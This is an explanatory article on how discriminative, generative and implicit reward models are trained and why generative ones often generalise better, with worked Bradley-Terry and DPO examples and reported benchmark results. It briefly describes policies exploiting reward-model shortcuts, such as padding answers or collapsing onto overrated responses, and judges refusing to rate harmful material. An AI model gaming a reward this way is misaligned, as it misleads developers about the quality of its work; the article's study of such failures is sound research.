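# Discriminative and generative reward models: how the training objective shapes what a reward model learns

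## What a reward model is and how the two kinds are trained

A reward model scores or compares a language model's answers. Developers use one because asking people to judge millions of answers during training would be far too slow and expensive. Instead, they collect a limited number of human comparisons, fit a model to them, and use its output in place of human judgement. They usually make the reward model by further training an existing language model.

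Reward models come in two broad kinds. A discriminative reward model gives each answer a numerical score and is trained to score the preferred answer above the other one. A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, which can be a single label ("A" or "B") or a critique that ends in a verdict. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, follows an earlier taxonomy that adds a third class, implicit rewards, which come from the probabilities that a language model gives to whole answers. Researchers disagree about which kind learns better criteria for judging answers. The disagreement is hard to follow without exact definitions, because the kinds differ in the loss (the quantity that training minimises), the read-out (how the network outputs the reward) and often the data, and many comparisons change several of these at once.

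### What the judgements are for

The simplest use of a reward model is to rank several answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N sampling builds on this. A developer draws N answers from a language model, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the top one, without changing the language model. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) select solutions to maths problems this way in *Generative Verifiers*.

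In reinforcement learning the reward model changes the language model. The model in training (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $r$ the reward. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without that price, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains, the policy can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

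Reinforcement learning also needs more than a ranking of answers. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Each answer therefore needs its own score, and the size of the gaps between scores matters. A linear head outputs these scores directly. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that only picks the better of two answers does not, so the developer has to decide how to turn its picks into scores.

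### One pair and the Bradley-Terry loss

The training data are mostly preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one that a rater preferred (the chosen response) and one that the rater did not (the rejected response). *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes a short example. The prompt asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean, and the two responses are "Dolphin and shark." and "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Suppose the rater chose the first response because it names two species, as the prompt asked, while the second names three.

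The standard way to turn such a label into a training signal goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it as follows. Each item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so one writes $p = e^{r}$ and lets the score $r$ be any number at all. Dividing through by $e^{r_i}$ gives

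$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

This is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, applied to the difference between the two scores.

A discriminative reward model supplies the scores. The developer adds a linear head to a language model, a vector $u$ of learned weights, and multiplies it with the hidden representation $h$ that the network computes at the last token of the response, so that $r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$. The two responses go through the network separately, each with the prompt in front of it, so the score of one does not depend on the other. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the rater's actual choice:

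$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

with $y_c$ for the chosen and $y_r$ for the rejected response.

Suppose the model gives "Dolphin and shark." a score of 1.2 and the longer answer 0.4. The difference, called the score margin, is 0.8. The sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.69, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the short answer is 69%, and the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. At a margin of 4, the loss is about 0.02. The loss is above zero at any finite margin, so training can always lower it slightly by widening the margin between two scores that are already in the right order.

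Only the difference counts. Add 5 to both scores and they become 6.2 and 5.4; the margin is still 0.8, and the probability and the loss stay where they were. Zhao proves the general version, in which the added amount can be any function $c(x)$ of the prompt:

$$\big(r(x,y_c) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_r) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

The data therefore cannot fix the zero point of the scale, which can differ between prompts. A coding answer that scores 3.0 is not necessarily better than an answer to the ocean question that scores 1.2. This is mostly harmless for the uses described above. Best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes any constant shared by the group's scores.

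Raters sometimes also say how much better the chosen response was (the user margin), and the plain loss throws that information away. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, used a version that subtracts the user margin $m$ inside the sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

If the rater had given the two ocean answers 4 and 3 points out of 5, then $m = 1$ and the loss in the example would rise from 0.37 to 0.80, so the scores would have to move further apart to bring the loss back down. The margin term never became standard. According to the textbook, the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing its benefit shrink with scale.

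### What a pair leaves open

A preference label records which response the rater chose, but not why. The chosen ocean answer follows the request for two species, but it is also shorter than the rejected answer and isn't a full sentence. A model that scores short answers higher therefore ranks this pair correctly, with a loss as low as that of a model that counts the species.

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the preferred response in the training data but does not make a response better. Length is the standard example, and the shortcut usually favors longer responses, the reverse of the ocean pair. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) lists overly verbose answers among the signs that chat models have exploited a reward model's shortcuts. Reinforcement learning makes shortcuts more harmful because the policy learns to produce as much of the rewarded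 feature as it can, even when users don't want it.

A model has memorised a pair to the extent that it judges the pair correctly because the pair was in its training data. Verhoeven and colleagues measure this by comparing models that trained on a pair with models that did not. Some memorisation is normal and can help, but developers guard against too much of it, typically by training on the preference data for only one pass. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and nine responses make 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and scattering them through the dataset caused overfitting, so the developers put all pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses.

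To find out what a reward model has learned, researchers test it on pairs that it did not train on. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with ties counting half. In-distribution test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, and out-of-distribution pairs come from a different one. An in-distribution test can fail to reveal a shortcut, because the feature the model relies on goes with the preferred response in the test pairs too. A model can also handle one kind of out-of-distribution shift and fail at another. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level shifts, where the responses are paraphrased or translated but keep their meaning, from domain shifts, where a model trained on general chat has to judge maths or code.

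### Predicting a label

A label-token reward model has no linear head. It is a language model that reads an instruction, the prompt and both responses in a single text, and then predicts the next token, which should be A if the first response is better and B if the second is. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of language-model training, applied to that one token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(\ell \mid c, x, y_a, y_b)$$

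Here $c$ is the instruction, $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the responses in the order they appear, and $\ell$ is the correct label. If the model gives probability 0.69 to the label of the short ocean answer, the loss is 0.37, the same as in the Bradley-Terry example (with two labels, the two losses are nearly the same function).

Since both responses now sit in one text, their order can matter. Language models often favour whichever response stands in a particular place, regardless of content. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, deal with this by asking twice, once in each order, and averaging. They also need a way to score one response by itself, so they have the language model write a reference response $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and take as the reward the probability that the new response beats it:

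$$r(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\pi(\mathrm{A} \mid c, x, y, y_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \pi(\mathrm{B} \mid c, x, y_{\mathrm{ref}}, y)\Big)$$

If the longer ocean answer is the reference, and the model gives "Dolphin and shark." a probability of 0.69 when it comes first and 0.57 when it comes second, the reward is 0.63. The reward always lies between 0 and 1, and it depends on the reference, so a weak reference makes every answer look good. In reinforcement learning, the reference is often the policy's own greedy answer, which it produces by taking the most probable token at each step.

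A generative reward model can also be trained without pairs. Zhang and colleagues show the model a single maths solution, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. The training data is solutions labelled correct or incorrect. Their discriminative baseline trains on the same kind of label with a binary cross-entropy loss, so discriminative reward models do not always use the Bradley-Terry loss. Results from this setting may not carry over to pairs like the ocean one, where both answers name real sea animals and the rater's choice is partly a matter of taste.

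### Writing a critique before the verdict

A critique-writing reward model writes an assessment of the responses, then gives its verdict. On the ocean pair, one model that Mahan and colleagues trained wrote that the short answer lacks depth and detail, and that the longer one is more informative but names three species instead of the two requested. It concluded that the short answer is more suitable. A model that was instructed to judge but not trained to do so credited the longer answer for its more comprehensive list.

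The most direct way to train such a model is to show it written examples. If $z$ is the critique and $\ell$ the correct label, the loss covers both:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(z \mid x, y_a, y_b) - \log \pi(\ell \mid x, y_a, y_b, z)$$

Raters rarely write critiques, so the examples mostly come from language models. In the simplest method, called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), the model writes its own critiques and the developer keeps those that reach the right verdict. This filter is weak because there are only two possible verdicts, so a random guess passes half the time. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the surviving critiques were poor, and got better ones by giving the critic a reference solution to compare against. Developers can also reveal the correct label and ask a model to justify it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *RM-R1* with strong models such as OpenAI's o3 and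 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and train on about 8,700 of the results. These critiques may have little to do with the rater's reasons, since the model that wrote them knew the answer in advance and only had to make it sound right.

Reinforcement learning can do without written examples. The reward model then plays the part of the policy: it writes a judgement $j$, critique and verdict together, and receives a reward for the verdict alone. Chen and colleagues use

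$$R(j) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and maximise its expected value with GRPO, minus a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. This is outcome-only supervision. Nothing in $R$ grades the critique, so a sound argument and a silly one earn the same reward if they end in the same letter. The instructions do give the critique some shape. Their prompt has the model sort each task into "chat" or "reasoning". For chat it must draw up weighted criteria and apply them to both responses; for reasoning it must first solve the problem itself. In their main recipe reinforcement learning comes after a round of training on written examples, because they found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the model's full reasoning ability.

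Mahan and colleagues also try a method between the two. They form preference pairs from critiques that led to the right verdict and critiques that led to the wrong one, then train the model to make the successful critiques more probable.

To get a graded score, a developer can sample several critiques of the same answer and average the probability of the favourable verdict over them. For the yes-or-no version with $K$ critiques $z_1, \dots, z_K$ this is

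$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi(\mathrm{Yes} \mid x, y, z_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues use $K = 32$. Averaging reduces the effect of any single bad critique, but the model must generate 32 critiques, while a linear head needs one pass through the network.

### Reading the reward off a language model

The implicit reward model comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for training a language model on preference pairs without reinforcement learning, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It starts from the reinforcement-learning objective above. For a given reward $r$, that objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as

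$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward answers, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes them sum to one. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

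Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But it depends on the prompt alone, and a term that depends on the prompt alone drops out of the Bradley-Terry loss. One can therefore leave it out, put the language model in training in the place of $\pi^{*}$, and define

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on these rewards. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of "Dolphin and shark." from −9 to −5 and lowered that of the longer answer from −20 to −24. The rewards are 0.4 and −0.4, the margin is 0.8, and the loss is again 0.37. DPO computes the reward from the probabilities of the individual tokens in the response, such as "Dolphin" and "and", whereas the linear head computes it from a single vector that summarises the whole response. The network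 that assigns the reward can also write answers, and most people who use DPO train it for that purpose and get the reward model as a by-product.

### Two meanings of "generative"

The word "generative" has an older meaning in statistics, where $x$ is the input of a classifier and $y$ is its label (in the formulas above, $y$ is a response). A generative classifier models the inputs given the label, $p(x \mid y)$. To filter spam, it would learn what spam and ordinary mail look like, then use Bayes' rule to work out which of the two a new message is more likely to be. A discriminative classifier models the label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, without learning what a typical message looks like.

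In the reward-model literature, a "generative" reward model is one that gives its verdict as text. A label-token reward model takes a prompt and two responses as input and learns the probability of the label, A or B, given that input, so it is discriminative in the statistical sense. Mahan and colleagues describe theirs as a classifier trained with next-token prediction. A model that also writes a critique is still discriminative, because it produces both the critique and the verdict given the responses. Theorems and folklore about generative classifiers in statistics therefore mostly do not apply to generative reward models.

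The match isn't perfect, because some designs do model the responses. Zhang and colleagues by default add a term to the loss that also trains their verifier to write correct solutions. This is close to learning $p(x \mid y)$ for one of the two labels. Wang and colleagues, in GRAM, first train the model to write pairs of responses, without labels, and then train it to compare them. The implicit reward model computes its reward from the probability of the response, as a statistician's generative model would, but it is trained with the same discriminative loss as the linear head.

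### The four designs side by side

Razin and colleagues stress that a linear-head reward model and an implicit one can share the same data, loss and starting language model, and differ only in how they compute the reward. The other designs differ from each other in more than one column of the table.

| Design | Loss | Read-out | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | Bradley-Terry loss on the two scores | Linear head on the hidden representation at the last token | Preference pairs, sometimes with user margins |
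| Label-token | Cross-entropy on one verdict token | Probability of the verdict token, ideally averaged over both orders | Preference pairs, or single responses with a correct/incorrect label |
| Critique-writing | Cross-entropy on critique and verdict, or reinforcement learning with a reward for the right verdict | The verdict after the critique, or its probability averaged over several critiques | Labels plus written critiques, or labels alone (outcome-only supervision) |
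| Implicit | Bradley-Terry loss on the implicit rewards | Log-probability of the response relative to a reference model, times $\beta$ | Preference pairs |

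## The view that generative training generalises better

A language model can usually pick the better of two answers before any training as a judge. Proponents of generative reward models argue that generative training builds on this ability, while discriminative training makes little use of it. They therefore expect generative models to do better on unfamiliar pairs, though the two kinds may do equally well on pairs that resemble the training data.

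### The argument

A generative reward model is trained to predict the next token, the same task the language model was pretrained on. Zhang and colleagues point out that a verdict such as "Yes" is another token, so the model can use what it learned in pretraining about words like "correct" and "better". A linear head is a new set of weights that must be learned from the preference labels alone. The generative form also lets the developer add other text tasks to the same training run, such as solving the problem or explaining what is wrong with an answer.

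A pairwise generative model also takes both responses as input at once. In the ocean example, a linear head has to score "Dolphin and shark." without access to the other answer, whereas a label-token model can use the fact that one answer names two species and the other three. Mahan and colleagues stress that their model directly estimates the probability that one response beats another, which is more general than giving each response a fixed score. With fixed scores, if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Human preferences sometimes form a cycle, for instance when raters weigh brevity in one comparison and accuracy in the next, and no set of fixed scores can represent that.

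In GRAM, Wang and colleagues add an argument about overfitting. The Bradley-Terry loss gives a strong training signal, and a capable language model can easily learn to map each training input straight to a suitable score. The label-token model trains on noisier samples, because each one contains an instruction and two responses in a single sequence. They think this makes the task harder, which pushes the model towards criteria that apply more widely. This is slightly at odds with the previous argument, in which the second response was useful information rather than noise.

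### Evidence from maths solutions

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on verifiers, which judge whether a single solution is correct. They trained Google's Gemma models on about 7,200 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, each with up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions. They used other GSM8K problems for the in-distribution test. The harder tests used 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and the mathematics questions in MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. They also trained verifiers on string tasks, such as putting two to four words in alphabetical order, and tested them on longer lists.

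In one of their examples, a written critique catches an error that the discriminative verifier misses. The problem is to find how much Tim saves by replacing a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 and Hulu and Disney Plus for $10 each, with 20% off the pair. The solution counts $10 for Hulu and Disney Plus together, so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and the saving at $42 instead of $34. The discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999 out of 1. The critique-writing verifier calculated the correct bundle price, marked the step as wrong and gave an average score of 0.0015.

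When the critique-writing verifier chose among solutions from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. On abstract algebra in MMLU, the solver scored 37.9% with no verifier, 50% with the discriminative verifier and 53.5% with the critique-writing verifier, so the critiques account for 3.5 points of the gain. The critique-writing verifier's lead was 3.1 points on college mathematics, 1.3 on high-school mathematics and 0.5 on elementary mathematics. The lead grows with distance from the training problems, which fits the view that generative training generalises better, although both verifiers scored above 90% on elementary mathematics and had little room to differ there.

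The label-only version, which answers "Yes" or "No" without a critique, is the better test of the loss itself. Zhang and colleagues found that it did about as well as the discriminative verifier, or slightly better. The two designs were unusually similar, since the discriminative verifier took its score from the network's output for a reserved token and had no separate linear head. By default, the label-only version was also trained to write correct solutions, which improved verification on every task in their ablation. Next-token prediction alone therefore explains very little of any advantage from generative training.

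The critique-writing version also had other advantages. Its training critiques came from a program (for the string tasks) or from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was given a correct solution. These critiques identified where each error was, while the discriminative verifier was trained only on whether a solution contained an error. At test time, the critique-writing version averaged over 32 critiques per solution, though on college mathematics a single critique was enough to beat the discriminative verifier.

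### Evidence from preference pairs

Mahan and colleagues made the comparison on preference pairs. All their models started from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained one group on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs on general instructions, and another on UltraInteract, which covers maths, code and logic. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on the pairs in RewardBench, a public benchmark with sections on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

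When trained on UltraFeedback, the Bradley-Terry and label-token models both scored between 73% and 74% on held-out pairs. The best critique-writing model, which was trained on preference pairs of successful and failed critiques, scored about the same, at 73.9%. On RewardBench, the critique-writing model scored 81.9% and the label-token model 78.9%, both ahead of the Bradley-Terry model. Much of the critique-writing model's lead over the label-token model came from safety, where it scored 91.0%, compared with 81.8% for the best model without critiques.

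Training on UltraInteract produced a much wider split. The Bradley-Terry model scored about 94% in-distribution, ahead of the critique-writing model's 90.2%. On the reasoning section of RewardBench, it scored below 50%, which is worse than chance, while the label-token model scored 70.8% and the critique-writing model 87.2%. The Bradley-Terry model must have learned some criterion that works on UltraInteract but favours the worse response more often than not on this section of RewardBench, which is the kind of failure the view predicts.

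The label-token model, trained on UltraInteract labels, was also a worse judge of unfamiliar reasoning than the original LLaMA model with a suitable prompt. The original model, with no preference training, scored 76.6% on the same reasoning pairs when asked to explain itself before judging.

The number of critiques matters here too, because Mahan and colleagues took a majority vote over 32 samples for every generative score. They report that voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench after UltraFeedback training. If that applies to the 81.9%, a single critique would have scored about 78%, roughly level with the label-token model. After UltraInteract training, voting added 4.9 points on RewardBench, far less than the gap on reasoning, so the critiques' advantage there does not depend on voting.

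Some generative training methods generalised badly. One variant was trained on justifications that a separate model wrote after seeing the correct label. It matched the best critique-writing model on held-out pairs from both datasets but did worse than the untrained LLaMA model on RewardBench. Another variant used critiques from the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B in its first round of training. Over three rounds, its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 63.4% on RewardBench, but only from 70.5% to 69.6% on UltraFeedback. Mahan and colleagues suspect that critiques written by another model differ too much from what the reward model would write itself, so on new tasks it departs from what it learned in training.

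Training the model to imitate its own successful critiques barely changed its in-distribution accuracy, which was 67.4%, compared with 67.75% for the untrained model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar result for judges of creative writing, where this method reached 60.7% and the untrained model 60.0%. A generative read-out doesn't guarantee good criteria, either in or out of distribution.

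### Prompted judges on a leaderboard

The benchmark *RMB* is often cited in support of generative reward models. To build it, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected about 3,200 prompts from real users across 49 scenarios, had 14 language models answer them, and turned the answers into preference pairs. They ranked 19 reward models and concluded that generative models "show great promise in reward modeling". OpenAI's GPT-4o came first with an overall score of 0.738, followed by Qwen2-72B-Instruct with 0.723. The best discriminative model, Starling-RM-34B, came third with 0.712.

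This is weak evidence about the effect of training, because most of the generative entries were general-purpose language models that the researchers prompted to judge, with no training as reward models. Several are also far larger than the discriminative models they were compared with. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between a model's performance as a judge and its rank on a public leaderboard for chat models. The labels may also have favoured GPT-4o, because they came from GPT-4 Turbo, a model from the same company. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched those of human annotators on 75% to 78% of a sample.

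Three models built on Llama 3.1 8B allow a fairer comparison. Skywork-Reward, which is discriminative, scored 0.693. Skywork-Critic, a generative model from the same developer, scored 0.620, and the plain instruction-tuned model with a prompt scored 0.490. The two Skywork models may differ in their training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result goes against the view that generative training generalises better.

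RMB also has a best-of-N test, in which a reward model has to prefer the best answer to every other answer on a list, so one mistake fails the whole item. Nearly all the models scored lower on lists than on pairs, and the generative ones dropped more. On harmlessness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.764 on pairs to 0.518 on lists, and Starling from 0.795 to 0.674. Zhou and colleagues note that some generative judges give neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety policies. They left the generative models out when they checked whether RMB scores predict how good the selected answers are on other benchmarks, so the promise they describe for these models is limited to judging.

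### The plain comparison in GRAM

GRAM contains a much better controlled test. In a preliminary comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a discriminative and a label-token reward model on the same pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, once with 400,000 pairs and once with 40,000. They tested both on 1,000 held-out pairs from the same collection and on about 3,000 pairs from RewardBench. The discriminative model did better in-distribution, and the label-token model did better on RewardBench.

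The main experiments repeat this comparison with two LLaMA models and 400,000 pairs, and add a second out-of-distribution test, HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Starting model | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | Discriminative | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
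| | Label-token | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| | GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | Discriminative | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| | Label-token | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| | GRAM | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 68% varies by chance by about 1.5 points either way. The discriminative model's in-distribution lead is not much larger than this, although it appears at both model sizes. The generative model's lead of about 6 points on RewardBench is well outside this range. At 8B, the generative model leads in every section: by 7.9 points on chat, 5.8 on difficult chat, 4.7 on safety and 5.0 on reasoning.

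Two other experiments point the same way. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues again trained both kinds of reward model on one labelled dataset, starting from LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. The generative model was clearly better at ranking responses, but its advantage was much smaller when it was used as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares generative and discriminative value models, which estimate how much reward a policy can expect from a given point in its answer. The generative model had modestly lower error than the discriminative one on familiar maths problems, and less than half the error on AIME24, a set of harder competition problems. Value models learn from outcomes rather than human preferences, so this second result is supporting evidence at most.

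### Training on response pairs without labels

GRAM itself goes further than the plain label-token model. Its first training stage uses prompts with two responses each and no indication of which is better. The model reads the prompt and learns to write both responses, one after the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pre}} = -\log \pi(y_a \mid x) - \log \pi(y_b \mid x, y_a)$$

For the ocean prompt, the model would learn to produce "Dolphin and shark." and then, given that answer, the longer sentence about sharks, whales and dolphins. The order of the responses doesn't matter, so developers can swap them to get more varied examples. Ordinary instruction training shows one good answer per prompt. Wang and colleagues expect that seeing two different answers teaches the model how answers to the same prompt can vary, which helps it compare them later.

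The second stage is ordinary label-token training, except that it uses label smoothing. The target probability of the correct label is 0.9 instead of 1, which discourages extreme confidence. The resulting loss amounts to a Bradley-Terry loss with an added penalty.

With LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRAM scored 11.0 points more than the plain discriminative model on RewardBench and 5.1 more than the plain label-token model. The results for the 3B model allow a finer breakdown:

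| Reward model (LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct) | RewardBench | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 72.8 | |
| Label-token | 78.8 | +6.0 |
| Label-token with label smoothing | 80.2 | +1.4 |
| The same after the first stage (GRAM) | 83.6 | +3.4 |

Less than a third of the total gain therefore comes from the stage without labels. When Wang and colleagues removed that stage in a separate ablation, the RewardBench score fell by 3.9 points. When they kept it but trained the model to write only the first response, the score fell by 1.9 points, which suggests that some of the stage's benefit comes from learning to write a second response given the first.

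The "unlabelled" data in these runs are the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback with the labels hidden. GRAM was therefore trained on no new prompts or responses, but it went through the pairs twice and the baselines only once. When Wang and colleagues varied the amount of unlabelled data, accuracy generally rose with it, and the largest gain came between zero and 200,000 pairs.

The content of the unlabelled pairs matters too. In an experiment on summaries, each model received 5,000 labelled summary pairs. A reward model trained only on these reached 56.5%. Adding a first stage of training on 100,000 general unlabelled pairs, with the summaries filtered out, raised this to 67.4%. Leaving the summaries in gave 71.6%, and using only summary pairs gave 74.7%. Some of what the model learns in the first stage therefore carries over to tasks that stage didn't cover, but part of the benefit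 comes from familiarity with the kind of text the model will later judge. That familiarity also reduces the number of labels needed. With 3,000 labelled summary pairs, GRAM reached 75.6%, close to the 77.8% of a reward model trained on 92,000.

In-distribution accuracy peaked at a label-smoothing value of 0.01 and RewardBench accuracy at 0.1. Wang and colleagues chose 0.1 after looking at both, so the RewardBench results with smoothing call for slight caution, because the same benchmark helped them choose the setting. The plain label-token model's 6-point lead is unaffected because that model used no smoothing.

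They also used the reward models for best-of-N sampling, with up to 244 responses per prompt. A "proxy" reward model trained on Unified-Feedback measured how well the chosen responses matched the training preferences, and an "oracle" trained on preferences closer to the test prompts approximated true quality. The discriminative model's choices scored well with the proxy but poorly with the oracle. As the number of candidates grew, the baselines' oracle scores eventually fell, which means that selection was favouring responses the reward models had overrated. GRAM largely avoided this. But the proxy was itself a discriminative model trained on Unified-Feedback, so some of its agreement with the discriminative model may come from their similar design.

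### What changes along with the loss

The advantage of generative models appears often enough that it is probably real. Its cause is harder to establish because no experiment here changes only the training objective.

| Comparison | Same labels and starting model? | What else differs on the generative side |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, label only | Yes | A question in the prompt; extra training on writing solutions |
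| Zhang and colleagues, critiques | Yes | The same extra training; written critiques to learn from; 32 critiques at test time |
| Mahan and colleagues, label-token | Yes | Detailed instructions; both responses in view |
| Mahan and colleagues, critiques | Yes | The same, plus critiques and a vote over 32 of them |
| Wang and colleagues, plain label-token | Yes | An instruction; both responses in view; an average over both orders |
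| Wang and colleagues, GRAM | Yes | The same, plus the first stage and label smoothing |
| Zhou and colleagues | No | Model, size and training |

Comparing two reward models can hide a failure if they differ in starting model as well as training objective. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a set of human-annotated preference data, builds its Bradley-Terry reward models on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. An attempt to build a critique-writing model on the same starting model failed, so the paper uses a 49B model that already had reasoning training instead. A comparison of the finished models therefore involves two different starting points and doesn't show that the generative recipe failed on the first.

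Mahan and colleagues instruct their generative models to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, to ignore the order of the responses, and not to let length influence the verdict. A Bradley-Terry model normally reads only the prompt and a response, without any such instructions. If the generative model then relies less on length, the reason could be the instruction about length rather than the generative training.

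Another possible explanation is that the label-token model sees both responses together. Mahan and colleagues also tested PairRM, which in its original design reads both responses together but outputs a score. Like the Bradley-Terry model, PairRM scored lower than the label-token model on RewardBench. This suggests that seeing both responses isn't enough, but the evidence is weak because PairRM differs from the label-token model in other ways too.

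Wang and colleagues' noise explanation remains a conjecture. They could have tested it by giving the discriminative model the same long input, with the instruction and both responses, while keeping the linear head. They could also have removed the instruction from the label-token model's input, or added irrelevant text to the discriminative model's input to see whether the extra difficulty alone improves generalisation. They report none of these tests. Since the label-token and Bradley-Terry losses are nearly the same function, any difference in the models' behaviour must come largely from their inputs and how their preferences are read out.

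### Better criteria or better-kept knowledge

A model can score high on RewardBench without training on the preference data. In Mahan and colleagues' experiments, a LLaMA model with no further training scored 77.8% by writing critiques and voting, only 1.1 points below the label-token model trained on 61,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they left out GRAM's second stage. The model had learned only to write pairs of responses and had never seen a preference label, but it still ranked responses about as well when a short suffix prompted it to answer A or B.

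So the generative models may do better on unfamiliar pairs because their training disturbs the language model's existing judgement less, rather than because they learn better criteria from the labels. The reason may not matter to a developer who wants a good general judge, but it matters a great deal if the labels express something that the language model's judgement didn't already reflect, such as a company's house style or the preferences of an unusual group of users. In that case the in-distribution results are the relevant ones, and on those the plain label-token model does as well as the discriminative one or slightly worse.

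As one of GRAM's baselines, Wang and colleagues trained a discriminative model with the language model's features frozen, so that training could not overwrite them. At 8B it fitted Unified-Feedback no better than the label-token model (66.6% against 66.8%), yet it scored lower on RewardBench (74.9% against 80.0%). Fitting the training pairs less closely was evidently not enough to generalise better, which counts against the idea that the label-token model generalises better simply because its task is harder to fit. Leaving the features intact was not enough either. The result best fits the argument from familiarity, which is that the language model already connects its knowledge to words like "better", while a linear head has to learn that connection from the preference labels. However, freezing is a crude intervention, and at 3B it made the discriminative model worse on all three tests.

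## The view that discriminative training can be repaired

Some researchers accept that discriminative reward models often fail on unfamiliar pairs, but they attribute the failures to the training data and the loss rather than to the linear head. They argue that a shortcut predicts the label in the training data, and that the loss does nothing to preserve what the language model had already learned. A developer can change both the data and the loss and still have a model that gives each response a single score.

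Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, show that the data alone can lead a reward model to learn a shortcut. If the chosen response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a model reaches 80% accuracy by counting tokens, without reading the prompt. They also prove that when a shortcut and real quality are perfectly correlated in the training pairs, it is impossible to tell from the labels which of the two the raters were rewarding. The proof doesn't depend on a linear head, and the model they set out to repair is a label-token model built on Google's Gemma 2.

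### What a scalar score saves

A reward model with a linear head needs 405 passes through the network to choose the best of 405 responses, the largest number in one of the experiments below. A label-token model that compares each response with a reference in both orders needs 810 passes, on longer inputs. A critique-writing model that averages 32 critiques per response must generate 12,960 critiques token by token. The same difference in compute recurs throughout reinforcement learning.

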